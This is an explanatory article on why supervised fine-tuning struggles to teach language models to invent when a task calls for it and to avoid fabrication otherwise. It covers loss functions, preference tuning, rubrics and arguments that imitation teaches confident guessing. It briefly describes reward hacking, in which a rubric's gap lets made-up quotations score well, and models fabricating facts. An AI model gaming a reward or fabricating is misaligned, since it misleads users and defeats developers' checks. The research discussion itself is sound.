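# Limits of supervised fine-tuning for teaching creativity without fabrication

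## What supervised fine-tuning is and what graded quality asks of it

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a stage in making AI assistants in which developers further train an existing language model to reproduce example answers to given prompts. Most commercial assistants have gone through it. It works well for habits that have a clear right form, such as answering a question instead of following it with another question, but it is less clear how well it works for judgements of degree. People want an assistant to be inventive when they ask for a bedtime story and to invent nothing when they ask for a biography, and many requests fall somewhere between the two. Examples good enough to teach that balance are also expensive to write.

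### From base model to demonstration

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, much of it from the internet. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call the result a *base model*, which has had this pre-training but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

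A base model has absorbed a great deal of information, but it does not reliably answer questions. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of OpenAI's pre-trained GPT-3, which may continue "What is the capital of France?" with "(2 points)", as an exam paper would. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how two models complete "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later training stages, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

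SFT trains a model on *demonstrations*, each of which pairs a prompt with an answer for the model to imitate. People write some demonstrations, and language models now write many of the rest. Learning by imitating recorded behaviour is called *behaviour cloning*. Another example is training a car to steer from recordings of human drivers.

### What one training step changes

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, give the quantity that SFT minimises. With p for the model's probabilities, it reads:

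L = −E[log p(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the demonstrated answer, and p(y|x) is the probability that the model, given x, would produce exactly y. E is the average over all the demonstrations in the dataset. Logarithms of probabilities are negative or zero, so the minus sign makes L zero or positive, and L shrinks as the model finds the demonstrated answers more probable. L is usually called *cross-entropy loss*, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes cross-entropy as the model's "surprise" at the right answer.

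*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the probability of a whole answer, p(y|x), as the product of the probabilities of each token given the prompt and the tokens before it. Taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum, so each token adds separately to the loss. If a demonstration contains the words "she rowed" and the model gives "rowed" a probability of 2% after "she", that token adds about 3.9 to the loss (using natural logarithms). At 90%, it would add about 0.1.

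In each training step, the training program takes a batch of demonstrations, computes the loss, works out which direction to move each of the model's parameters to lower it, and moves them all slightly that way. "Rowed" becomes a little more probable after "she" in that context. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one, so the alternatives together lose what "rowed" gains, whether they were good or bad. The program leaves the prompt's tokens out of the loss, so the model learns to produce answers rather than predict users' questions.

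SFT uses the same loss function as pre-training but takes much smaller steps. According to *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter in the web edition of Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, the developers of the open model OLMo 2 used a peak learning rate (the size of each adjustment) of 0.0003 in pre-training and 0.00001 in SFT, thirty times lower. These small steps still change behaviour visibly. In an exercise from the same chapter, the reader trains a one-billion-parameter base model on about 10,000 human-written demonstrations. At the start the model rambles and repeats the prompt; after a few hundred steps it gives short answers and stops. Training also changes the model's responses to prompts outside the training set, because every prompt runs through the same parameters. This wider effect is the reason for doing SFT, but it also means that demonstrations can teach habits their writers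 never had in mind.

### Learning from judgements

SFT is usually only the first stage. In the pipeline that OpenAI's InstructGPT made standard in 2022, later stages use judgements about answers the model itself has written. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the order as SFT, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning, and adds that companies in practice repeat this loop.

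The basic unit of judgement is the *preference comparison*, a record of which of two answers to the same prompt a judge found better. The judge may be a person or another language model. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a judge needs only an opinion about the result, not the skill to produce it. A single comparison doesn't show how much better the preferred answer was.

Developers use many such comparisons to train a *reward model*, which gives any answer a score. They train it so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer a judge would choose. In the usual formula, a difference of zero means even odds, and a difference of two means the higher-scoring answer should win about 88% of the time.

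In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the language model writes its own answers, and the training program adjusts it to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The program usually also penalizes the model for drifting too far from its starting version. According to Lambert, SFT updates the model token by token towards one specific answer, while training on human feedback works on whole answers and shows the model both what a better answer looks like and what to avoid.

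*Preference tuning*, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO), is a shortcut that uses the comparisons directly and needs no separate reward model. For a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, the DPO loss that Raghavendra and colleagues give is

L = −E[log σ(βΔ)], where Δ = log(p(y₁|x)/p₀(y₁|x)) − log(p(y₂|x)/p₀(y₂|x))

In this formula, p₀ is a frozen reference model, normally the model before tuning. Each logarithm measures how much more probable an answer has become relative to p₀, and Δ is the preferred answer's logarithm minus the rejected one's. Training increases this difference. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the new model close to the reference model. This loss compares two answers, unlike the SFT loss, which uses only one.

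Scores can also come from a *rubric*, a written list of criteria against which a judge scores an answer. *RubricHub* (2026) generates rubrics automatically and gives each criterion a weight. An answer's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the maximum possible. RubricHub uses these scores as the reward in RL and also to choose demonstrations for SFT, by sampling several answers and keeping the best one if it clears a threshold. Imitation and judgement are therefore less separate than the order of the pipeline suggests, because a demonstration may have been selected by its score, even though SFT doesn't show the model the scores or the rejected answers.

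### One request, four answers

Suppose a user asks for a lively introduction, a few sentences long, to a marine biologist who really lived but whom few people have heard of. Suppose too that the surviving record amounts to this: she worked for thirty years at a small coastal research station, she rowed out every week to the same spot in the bay to take a sample with a fine net, and she published one monograph, on the copepods in those samples (copepods are tiny crustaceans, most of them smaller than a grain of rice). Here are four possible answers:

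- Dull and true: "She was a marine biologist who worked at a coastal research station for thirty years and published a monograph on copepods."
- Vivid and true: "Every week for thirty years she rowed to the same spot in the same bay and hauled up a net of animals smaller than rice grains. What she learned about them fills a book."
- Vivid with an invented quotation: the same two sentences, followed by "'The sea keeps its best secrets small,' she liked to tell her students." The record contains no such remark, and no students either.
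- An *abstention*, which means declining to answer or saying that one does not know: "I don't know enough about her to write an introduction."

The vivid and true answer is the best. The dull one comes second, since it misleads nobody and still tells the reader who she was. The abstention comes third because it is safe but useless. The answer with the quotation is the liveliest, but it should come last because a reader may well repeat the line as something she said. Ranking answers this way is a *graded judgement*, which treats them as better or worse and not simply right or wrong.

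Quality has finer degrees than these four. If the vivid answer said she rowed over "cold water", the bay's location might well support that. "At dawn" would be a guess, and the quotation is entirely invented. A careful editor would treat these three details differently, even though none of them is in the record.

A rubric can capture the rough order by giving 6 points if every factual claim has support in the record, 2 if the reader learns who she was, and 2 if the answer is vivid. The vivid and true answer then scores 1.0 and the dull one 0.8. The abstention gets 0.6, since it makes no claims about her that could fail the first criterion, and the answer with the quotation gets 0.4. Without the first criterion, the two vivid answers tie at the top, and a model in RL is not penalized for making up quotations. *CARE* (2026), a paper on rubric-based training, treats this sort of failure as *reward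 hacking*, in which the score stays high while the real quality falls because the rubric has a loophole or a gap.

How an abstention ranks against other answers depends on what the model knows. If the model's parameters hold nothing about the biologist and it cannot look her up, it can give the vivid and true answer only by luck, and admitting ignorance is the best it can do. When the facts are easy to come by, abstention is a bad answer. In a comparison that Jurafsky and Martin adapt from a public dataset, "I don't know what malaria is" is the rejected answer to a question about malaria. One proposed remedy for fabrication, *knowledge-aligned SFT*, restricts the demonstrations to claims that the base model already knows, which requires a way to find out what it knows. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) offers a practical test, originally devised for sorting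 errors. It counts a fact as accessible if the model answers correctly on any of a set of rephrased questions with no added hints. About ten rephrasings gave fairly stable labels.

If the user instead asks for a short story about an imaginary marine biologist, the ranking of the same four texts changes. The one with the quotation, previously the worst, is now the best, because a remembered saying helps bring a character to life. The vivid text without the quotation comes next. The dull one reads like a factual notice rather than a story, and the abstention makes no sense because the biologist doesn't exist. *Calibrated creativity* means getting both cases right by inventing as much as the task calls for and no more.

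### Invention, fabrication and "hallucination"

*Fabrication* is presenting something invented or unsupported as fact. The saying about the sea is a fabrication in the introduction but ordinary invention in the story, because the story doesn't present it as fact.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, explain more formally why the request matters. They argue that any judgement of a model's claims assumes a reference world, meaning whatever counts as true for the task. Suppose a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where he lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summarisation might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies factual question answering might call it correct. The reference world for the introduction to the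 biologist is the historical record. For the story, it is whatever the story has established, so a writer can still get things wrong, for example by having a heroine who cannot swim dive off the boat.

Liu and colleagues' definition of hallucination does not quite match fabrication, though. They count an output as a hallucination only if at least one of its claims is false, and they use a separate label for claims that nobody can show to be true or false. An invented quotation from an obscure scientist may well fall under that label, because no one can prove she never said it. It is still a fabrication, because the model had no grounds for it.

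"Hallucination" is the more common word in the literature, but its meaning varies between papers. It began in machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text. In summarisation it came to cover any statement the source does not support, even if the statement is true. *HAD* (2025), a paper on detecting hallucinations, applies it to output that looks credible but is factually wrong or unfaithful to the given context. Kim and colleagues want to reserve the word for confident errors, so that "I don't know" would never count as a hallucination. They audited 91 papers from five major conferences with the word in the title and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, and 4 said they had made that distinction in their own work. Two published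 hallucination rates may therefore measure different things, and one may penalise a model for abstaining when the other encourages it.

Researchers disagree about how much of the biologist ranking, and of its reversal for the story, a model can learn from demonstrations alone. Some argue that it cannot learn degrees of quality from them because the example answers are not graded. Others think the examples teach it to guess. A third group holds that good examples are enough. They differ on what causes fabrication, whether imitation can produce creative quality, whether a model can learn when to invent, and what the examples cost.

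## The case that example answers carry no grades

A demonstration comes with no score, no worse answer for comparison and no indication of which parts matter. Researchers who doubt that SFT can teach degrees of quality begin their argument with this missing information. In the marine biologist example, training on the vivid and true introduction makes that text more probable. But nothing in the training data shows that the dull introduction is nearly as good, or that the one with the invented quotation is much worse.

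Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, name two drawbacks of SFT. Good demonstrations are expensive, and some human preferences, such as those for less toxic or less biased text, are hard to express as correct answers. A writer can supply a polite answer, but "less toxic" describes how one answer compares with another, which a single answer can't show. A person who sees two answers can often quickly pick the less toxic one. The preference for writing that is lively but not made up is of the same kind.

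None of this makes SFT useless. The argument rests on four features of the procedure, each of which leaves out some information about how much worse the other answers are. The worked examples below use made-up numbers to keep the arithmetic short. Real measurements are given with the name of the study.

### Where the rest of the probability goes

Suppose two models, A and B, are both asked for the introduction. Each gives the demonstrated answer, which is vivid and true, a probability of 0.1. A real paragraph would have a far smaller probability, but the arithmetic is the same. Model A puts the other 0.9 on dull, true answers, and model B puts it on answers with an invented quotation. An editor grades the demonstrated answer 1, the dull ones 0.6 and those with an invented quotation 0, which is harsher than the rubric in the previous section.

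| Illustrative figures | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the demonstrated answer (grade 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability of dull, true answers (grade 0.6) | 0.9 | 0 |
| Probability of answers with an invented quotation (grade 0) | 0 | 0.9 |
| Loss on the demonstration | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Expected grade | 0.64 | 0.10 |

The loss is −ln 0.1 = 2.30 in both cases because the formula uses only the probability of the demonstrated answer. RL on the editor's grades would distinguish the models because it maximizes the expected grade.

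The same thing happens token by token. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) shows how the loss changes the raw scores from which a model computes its next-token probabilities. The loss pushes the demonstrated token's score up in proportion to one minus that token's probability, and pushes every other token's score down in proportion to its own probability. Suppose the demonstration continues "Every week she" with "rowed", and the model gives "rowed" a probability of 0.2, "went" 0.5 and "swam" 0.3. "Went" is true but a little flat, while "swam" is false. The push is 0.8 upwards on "rowed", 0.5 downwards on "went" and 0.3 downwards on "swam". The true alternative is pushed down harder than the false one because the model gave it a higher probability.

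There is some experimental evidence that a model's loss can fall while its answers get worse. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a graph-reasoning task and tracked how often at least one of N sampled answers was correct. This is the success rate of *best-of-N*, in which a system draws N answers and a judge keeps the best. As training went on, the models' overall fit to the data kept improving, but their best-of-N success rate could fall. For large N, a better predictor of success was coverage, which is measured by drawing answers from the data's own distribution and counting how often the model makes such an answer at least N times less probable than the data does. Fit is an average over all answers, so it can improve even as a few good answers become very improbable.

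Their task was small and artificial, and the paper is mainly about pre-training, so it doesn't show how often this happens when developers fine-tune an assistant. It also contains a result that favours imitation. Chen and colleagues prove that next-token training tends towards good coverage, and needs less data for this than for a good overall fit, provided the training data include good answers. Models A and B show why coverage is useful. If a judge draws ten answers from either model, the chance that the vivid and true introduction is among them is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A low loss therefore helps a developer who has a judge. Without a judge, a user who receives one answer has a nine in ten chance of getting dull text from A or a fabrication from B.

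### A wrong year and a slightly different style

SFT gives every token in an answer the same weight. *PriFT* (2026) presents a more general formula with an adjustable weight for each token, which becomes ordinary SFT when every weight equals 1.

For an illustration, suppose the demonstrated introduction has 60 tokens, and one of them settles the year in which the biologist published her monograph. The other 59 are matters of style. Start with a model that gives every demonstrated token a probability of 0.9, and change it in two ways:

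- Lower the year token from 0.9 to 0.1. The loss rises by ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20.
- Lower the 59 style tokens from 0.9 to 0.8. The loss rises by 59 × ln(0.9/0.8) = 6.95.

After the first change, the model gets the year wrong nine times in ten. After the second, it still gets the year right nine times in ten but more often writes "pulled up" where the demonstration has "hauled up". An editor would choose the second model, even though the first has the lower loss.

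This complaint is older than chat assistants. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI wrote in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) that training on likelihood does not distinguish between making up facts and choosing among synonyms. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) makes the same point about major and minor errors. Neither paper isolates the effect.

Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, come closer to measuring it. They fine-tuned models on 1,176 facts about housing law that differ between jurisdictions, choosing facts on which the base model had no confident belief. Each training answer contained the fact, a legal citation and some connecting prose. Because citations are long, they took up 81% of the loss weight, while the facts took up 5%. Heimann and Jacob then changed the weights so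 that facts, citations and prose each counted for a third. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Qwen3.5-9B-Base scored 0.56 on the trained questions before fine-tuning, 0.65 after ordinary SFT and 0.76 after the rebalanced version. It recalled the citations about equally well after either kind of training. When they instead dropped the boilerplate from the loss, the model learned the facts just as well, but its citation recall fell to 0.38.

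So weighting tokens equally does hurt learning, at least when a model is learning dry facts from formulaic text. The fix required information from outside the demonstrations about how important each token was. In Heimann and Jacob's main runs, this information came from the known structure of the legal answers. Having a language model label the tokens worked nearly as well where the groups used distinctive vocabulary. Groupings that used no labels recovered at most a third of the gain.

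Although tokens have equal weight in the loss, improbable ones get a stronger push in training, according to the formula that Li and colleagues give. The year, at a probability of 0.1, would get a push of 0.9, and a style token at 0.8 would get 0.2, so a single surprising fact does stand out. But the 59 style tokens together would still get 11.8, about thirteen times as much as the year. Li and colleagues also point out that a token can be improbable because it contains information the model lacked, or because the writer made a mistake or chose an odd word where the model had a good alternative. SFT pushes equally hard in both cases.

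### One good answer out of thousands

An open request has many good answers, but a dataset usually shows only one or a few. Li and colleagues describe a single demonstration as a mixture of essential content, interchangeable word choices, formatting conventions, stylistic preferences and the occasional error. They start from this description in developing their method and do not measure it separately, but it is hard to dispute for a request like the biologist's introduction.

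Suppose the introduction has ten places where the writer could choose among three equally good wordings. That makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 equally good answers, and the dataset contains one of them. A model that gives each wording a probability of one third has a loss of 10 × ln 3 = 10.99 at these ten places. A model that has nearly memorized the demonstrated text, and gives each of its wordings a probability of 0.9, has a loss of 1.05. Training lowers the loss, so it moves the first model towards the second. The second model writes no better than the first, and its answers vary much less.

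Developers can detect memorization by keeping some demonstrations out of training and measuring the loss on them. If another writer answers the same request and picks freely among the wordings, the model that spreads its probability evenly still has a loss of 10.99, while the memorizing model's loss averages 20.3. Developers can use this check to decide when to stop training, but it doesn't teach the model which words it was free to change.

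In the biologist's introduction, "hauled up" could become "pulled in", but "thirty years" could not become "forty years". A few demonstrations for the same prompt would show this if they varied the wording and kept the thirty years. With only one, the model has to rely on what it learned in pre-training. That is probably good enough for synonyms, since a base model has seen an enormous amount of ordinary English. Choices that depend on the task are harder. If the demonstration doesn't say that she rowed out "at dawn", the writer may have left the detail out on principle, because the record doesn't support it, or may never have thought of it. The text is the same in both cases, so the model can't tell from it whether inventing the detail would have been acceptable.

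### Writers who draw the line in different places

People who write demonstrations differ in skill and in what they count as embellishment. Suppose 100 writers each write an introduction to an obscure scientist. Seventy keep strictly to the record, twenty add a harmless guess such as "at dawn", and ten make up a quotation. If a model imitates this group perfectly, one in ten of its introductions will contain a made-up quotation. If strict answers are graded 1, guesses 0.5 and made-up quotations 0, the model averages 0.8, although most of the writers scored 1. Stiennon and colleagues describe the same problem with training on likelihood, which rewards a model for putting probability on every demonstration, including the poor ones.

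The best-known version of this argument is in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its second generation of open models. Many of the team at first preferred demonstrations because each one contains more information than a comparison. They stopped after collecting 27,540. When they compared 180 of these by hand with the fine-tuned model's answers, the model's were often as good, so they moved their effort to comparisons and eventually collected more than 1.4 million.

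They drew two conclusions from this experience. First, even skilled annotators write very differently from one another, and a model trained on their answers learns to produce bad ones as well as good ones but can't write better than the best annotators. Second, comparing answers avoids this limit, because people can judge answers they could not have written, just as people who cannot paint can still criticise a painting. A reward model trained on these comparisons soon gives bad answers low scores, and RL then trains the model to stop producing them.

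The reasoning is plausible, but the paper states it tentatively. It says people are "arguably" more consistent when comparing than when writing, and it only posits that human feedback explains the superior writing of language models. It does not measure whether judges agree with each other more than writers do. Judges do disagree. On a set of summary comparisons, Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time and hired labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time.

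Comparisons can also record how much better one answer is. Annotators for Llama 2 marked each preferred answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. Meta then trained its reward model with the loss

L = −log σ(r₁ − r₂ − m)

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the preferred and the rejected answer, and m is a margin that grows with the strength of the preference. If the two scores differ by 1, for example, the loss without a margin is 0.31. With a margin of 1 it is 0.69, so training pushes the scores further apart. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators used four levels again and could also edit the better answer, which gave some prompts three answers in order of quality. The edited text is itself something a model could imitate.

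On helpfulness data, the Llama 2 reward model picked the annotators' choice 80.7% of the time when they had called it significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time when they had called the difference negligible, which is slightly above chance. A reward model of this kind would probably penalize an invented quotation if annotators cared strongly about it, but it would be a poor guide to whether "cold water" is more acceptable than "at dawn".

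Even so, rough judgements can change a mixture of writers a great deal. Stiennon and colleagues used RL with the standard penalty for drifting from the SFT model, weighted by β. In the ideal solution, each answer's probability is its SFT probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so the probabilities sum to one. Suppose 90% of the SFT model's introductions are clean and 10% contain a made-up quotation, and judges prefer the clean version nine times out of ten. The gap in reward is then ln 9, or about 2.20. With β = 1, the odds of a clean answer rise from 9 to 1 to 81 to 1, and the share of answers with a made-up quotation falls from 10% to 1.2%.

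A model can also produce fewer bad answers without a judge. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) considers otherwise clean texts in which each sentence has a small, independent chance of a typo. With twenty sentences and a 5% chance each, a typical text has one typo, and only 36% of texts have none. But the most probable text can be free of typos, because at each point the clean version is more likely than any particular typo. A model that always looks for the most probable text can therefore make fewer typos than the people it learned from.

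This works less well for invention than for typos. If most of the writers invent the detail "at dawn", the most probable text will include it too. *Making the Most of your Model* also notes that the most probable text leaves out rare words for the same mathematical reason it leaves out typos. A bedtime story is worse without those words.

### What perfect imitation would inherit

Defenders of imitation have a strong reply to much of this in a proof from *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024). The paper studies behaviour cloning with the same logarithmic loss that SFT uses. It proves that the learner's performance approaches the expert's as the number of recorded examples grows, even though the learner never sees the reward that measures performance. The "expert" does not have to be good at the task. The central assumption is that some setting of the model's parameters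 would reproduce the expert's behaviour exactly. As the theory predicts, the learner's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task in experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, put the result in a form that fits language models. For any quality score between 0 and 1,

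average score of the model ≥ average score of the writers − D

where D is the Hellinger distance between the model's answers and the writers' answers, a standard measure that is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the model can match the writers, then with probability at least 1 − δ

D² ≤ 2 ln(M/δ)/n

Here n is the number of demonstrations and M is the number of candidate models that training chooses among. With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, D could be as large as 0.58 after 100 demonstrations, which guarantees very little. With 10,000 demonstrations, it is at most 0.058. A real network has far more than a million possible settings, so these figures only illustrate how the bound shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows.

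The score can be anything, including the grade of an editor who gives zero to every made-up quotation. The model never sees those grades, but it still ends up about as good as the people who wrote its examples by that editor's standard. This answers the claim that ungraded examples cannot pass on graded judgement. If the writers exercise that judgement consistently, a model that copies them closely enough will behave as though it had the judgement.

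Models A and B have the same loss on one demonstration, but their losses differ over a larger dataset. Suppose 60% of the demonstrations are vivid and true, 40% are dull and true, and none contains a made-up quotation. Model A's average loss is 1.42. Model B's is infinite if it gives dull answers no probability at all, and 4.14 if it gives them 0.001. B's loss is higher because the probability it gives to made-up quotations is taken from answers the writers do give. So the problem of the leftover probability disappears with enough data and a perfect fit. The trade-off between the year and the style also disappears, because a model that fits the writers perfectly gets both right.

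Showing the model only one of the thousands of good answers to a prompt also becomes less of a problem as the dataset grows, because the examples eventually show which wordings can vary and which facts stay the same. This happens slowly because no developer collects thousands of answers to one prompt, so the model has to generalize from other prompts.

Fine-tuning on ungraded examples reproduces the mix of writers behind them. If one writer in ten makes up quotations, a model that imitates the group perfectly will do so one time in ten, and more data only makes the imitation more exact. Developers can change the mix by selecting or weighting examples by grade, but someone has to grade them first.

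An experiment by Stiennon and colleagues is consistent with this picture. They fine-tuned models on Reddit users' summaries of their own posts, then had people rate summaries on a seven-point scale. The users' summaries got the top score for overall quality 23% of the time, and those of a 6.7-billion-parameter SFT model did so only slightly less often, at 20%. After further training on human comparisons, a model of the same size got the top score 45% of the time. Some of that gain came from its longer summaries, but after adjusting for length, people still preferred them to the users' summaries about 65% of the time. The models were small by current standards, and the users were easier to beat because they weren't professional writers.

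In practice the fit is never perfect. A model may be too small to represent how its writers write, and Rohatgi and colleagues show that the guarantee then no longer holds. They construct cases in which a nearly perfect candidate exists, but next-token training picks one whose squared distance from the writers grows in proportion to the length of the answer. They also prove that no method that adds up a loss over tokens can avoid this in the worst case. These cases were built to prove a theorem and don't estimate how far a real assistant is from its writers. But they show that the ideal case is not enough reason to dismiss the problems with leftover probability and equal token weights, particularly for long answers.

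### When grades have nothing to compare

Demonstrations help with one weakness of grades. Razin and colleagues prove that RL barely changes a model's response to a prompt when all the answers the model is likely to give earn about the same score, even if that score is low. If a base model rambles whenever it is asked for an introduction, and an editor gives every attempt 0.1, RL has no better answer to reinforce. Training on a demonstration still changes the model, because the loss stays high until the demonstrated text becomes probable.

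The researchers tested GPT-2 and T5-base, two small older models, on seven ordinary text-generation datasets. Three of the datasets contained a considerable number of prompts where the base model's answers were all about equally poor, and RL changed those answers little. The more common such prompts were in a dataset, the further RL fell behind SFT. A short round of SFT before RL largely removed the problem. On some datasets, SFT on 1% of the prompts was enough for RL to reach 96% of the reward it reached after SFT on all of them.

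## The case that example answers teach a model to guess

The proof in favour of imitation assumes that the model can do whatever its writers do, but it often can't supply the facts they supply. If a writer looks up the biologist's birthplace and the model never encountered it in pre-training, the model can state it only by luck. Some researchers conclude that such demonstrations do harm even when every word is true. They argue that the model learns to answer in the same form and with the same confidence, and guesses when it doesn't have the fact.

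Leo Gao, an AI researcher, published the argument in a general form in December 2021. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied it to chat assistants in a talk at Berkeley in April 2023. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg wrote up Schulman's version that month and added to it.

### Acting on facts the model never saw

Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, starts from the fact that a person and a model rarely know the same things. A person with more common sense than the model needs to ask fewer clarifying questions. A model that copies this person asks just as few, and then has to act without the answers. What it does next follows from a standard identity in probability:

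P(x) = Σ P(x|h) P(h)

Here x is what the person does or writes, h is something the person knows and the model doesn't, and the sum runs over every possible value of h. Drawing x from P(x) gives the same results as drawing a value of h from the model's own probabilities and then acting as if the model had observed it.

Suppose a writer has found the biologist's birthplace in a parish register. The model has only her name and the fact that she worked on the Norwegian coast, and it gives Bergen a probability of 0.4, Stavanger 0.3, Ålesund 0.2 and Tromsø 0.1. If every demonstration states a birthplace, a model that imitates them as closely as it can will always name one of these towns, in those proportions and without hedging, as the writer did. If the probabilities are accurate, it will be right 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 30% of the time. Always choosing Bergen would raise that to 40%.

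Gao stresses that this failure is silent. If developers forget to supply something the writer relied on, the model simply picks a value. It is impractical to put everything the writer knew into each prompt, though possible in theory, because people rely on far too much unstated knowledge. The writer and the model can also differ in ability. A person who is good at mental arithmetic seldom needs a calculator, and a model that copies this habit will skip the calculator for sums it can't do.

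Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues had described a further problem two months before Gao, in *Shaking the foundations* (2021). In their example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who knows which is which always opens the right one. A model trained on records of these choices doesn't know where the prize is, so it opens each box with probability 1/2. But in the records, the opened box always held the prize. Once the model has opened a box, it therefore treats its own guess as evidence and predicts a prize with certainty, when the true chance is still 1/2. Similarly, a model that has guessed "born in Bergen" in a biography may go on to describe a childhood on the Bergen quays.

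A model could avoid guessing by admitting ignorance. *Against mimicry*, an older Arbital post by Paul Christiano, helps explain why imitation doesn't teach it to do so. In the post's example, a person stacks blocks successfully 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and knocks them over the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can knock them over just as the person does. By several natural measures of similarity, the robot imitates the person best by knocking the blocks over every time. The user would much prefer slow success, but the person never stacks slowly. Imitation has the same problem with "I don't know", because a writer who knows a person's birthplace never gives that answer.

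### From Schulman's talk to Goldberg's essay

According to The Decoder, an AI news site, Schulman described a pre-trained model in his talk as containing a kind of knowledge graph, a store of facts and the links between them. Fine-tuning teaches the model a function that reads from this store and produces text. If a demonstration gives "Sci-Fi" as the genre of Star Wars, that fact is probably in the store already, and the model learns to give correct answers. If a demonstration gives "Solo" as the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and the store doesn't contain that name, the model learns to produce answers that aren't in its store.

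Schulman pointed out that the people who write example answers can check whether "Solo" is correct, but they usually can't tell whether the model already knows it. He thought the same problem arises when one model writes example answers for another, and predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would learn to follow instructions but also to hallucinate more.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) says that supervised training "teaches the model to lie". He says he is mostly repeating Schulman, but he explains one step more fully than Schulman's talk did. Training on an example answer that contains a fact the model lacks can have two effects. The model may memorize that one question and answer, which is harmless but helps little with other questions. Or it may generalize, as developers want, and learn to answer questions even when it lacks the answers.

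He limits this claim to questions that the model must answer truthfully from its own knowledge. He treats creative requests separately, as well as requests based on a supplied text, for which he thinks supervised training works very well. The claim covers the biologist's introduction if the user gives only her name, but not if the user pastes in the record. It also doesn't cover the short story about an imaginary biologist. So the argument explains why a model might make up her birthplace, but not how it could learn to write well about the facts it has.

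Goldberg says his argument "provably holds", but the essay contains no proof, and a lot depends on what the model generalizes from the examples. Readers objected in the comments that training all of a model's parameters can add "Solo" to its knowledge, as pre-training would, without teaching it to answer blindly. One of them also pointed out that in OpenAI's InstructGPT results, the SFT models hallucinated less than both the base models and the RL-trained models. The first objection shows that a true but unfamiliar answer doesn't necessarily do harm, but not that the model learns only the fact. A single training step may make "Solo" more probable and also make the model a little more likely to name a film the next time it doesn't know one.

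### When the writer knows less

The mismatch can also be reversed, with the model having more knowledge than the person it copies. Gao describes such a model gathering information it doesn't need, because the person needed it, and then ignoring it so that its decision is as poor as the person's. He considers this less dangerous than guessing, though it wastes resources and could lead developers to underestimate the model.

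Goldberg gives a case closer to everyday practice, in which developers train an open model on a GPT model's answers. The open model may learn to abstain wherever the GPT model did, including on questions it could have answered. Human writers can cause the same problem. A writer who can't find the biologist's birthplace might write that nobody knows it, which would train a model that had learned it from the parish register to withhold it. One dataset can teach both guessing and needless abstention, because a writer may know more than the model about one subject and less about another.

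### When answering pays

Whether a model should answer depends on how likely it is to be right and how much harm a wrong answer does. Score a correct answer 1, a wrong one −w and an abstention 0. If the model's best guess is right with probability p, answering earns on average

p − w(1 − p)

This is greater than zero only if p is greater than w/(1 + w). For the model that gives Bergen a probability of 0.4, and for another whose best guess is right with probability 0.95, the results are:

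| Penalty w | Answer only if p exceeds | Average score for answering at p = 0.4 | Average score for answering at p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −1.40 | 0.80 |

Without a penalty, guessing always pays. With a penalty of 1 or 3, the first model should abstain and the second should answer.

Researchers now use the same rule to evaluate models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. A threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. (For a threshold of 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3, as in the table.) *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests products that retrieve documents before answering, sets the penalty at 4, so answering improves the expected score only when the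 model's chance of being right is above 80%.

The rule also shows why no fixed set of demonstrations can suit every model. With a penalty of 3, the demonstration "I don't know where she was born" is right for the first model, which scores 0 instead of the average of −1.40 it would get by guessing. It is wrong for the second model, which gives up an average of 0.80 and learns to withhold something it very probably knows. Replacing the demonstration with "She was born in Bergen" helps the second model but teaches the first to guess. A hedge such as "She was probably born in Bergen" doesn't solve the problem, because the right strength of hedge also depends on p.

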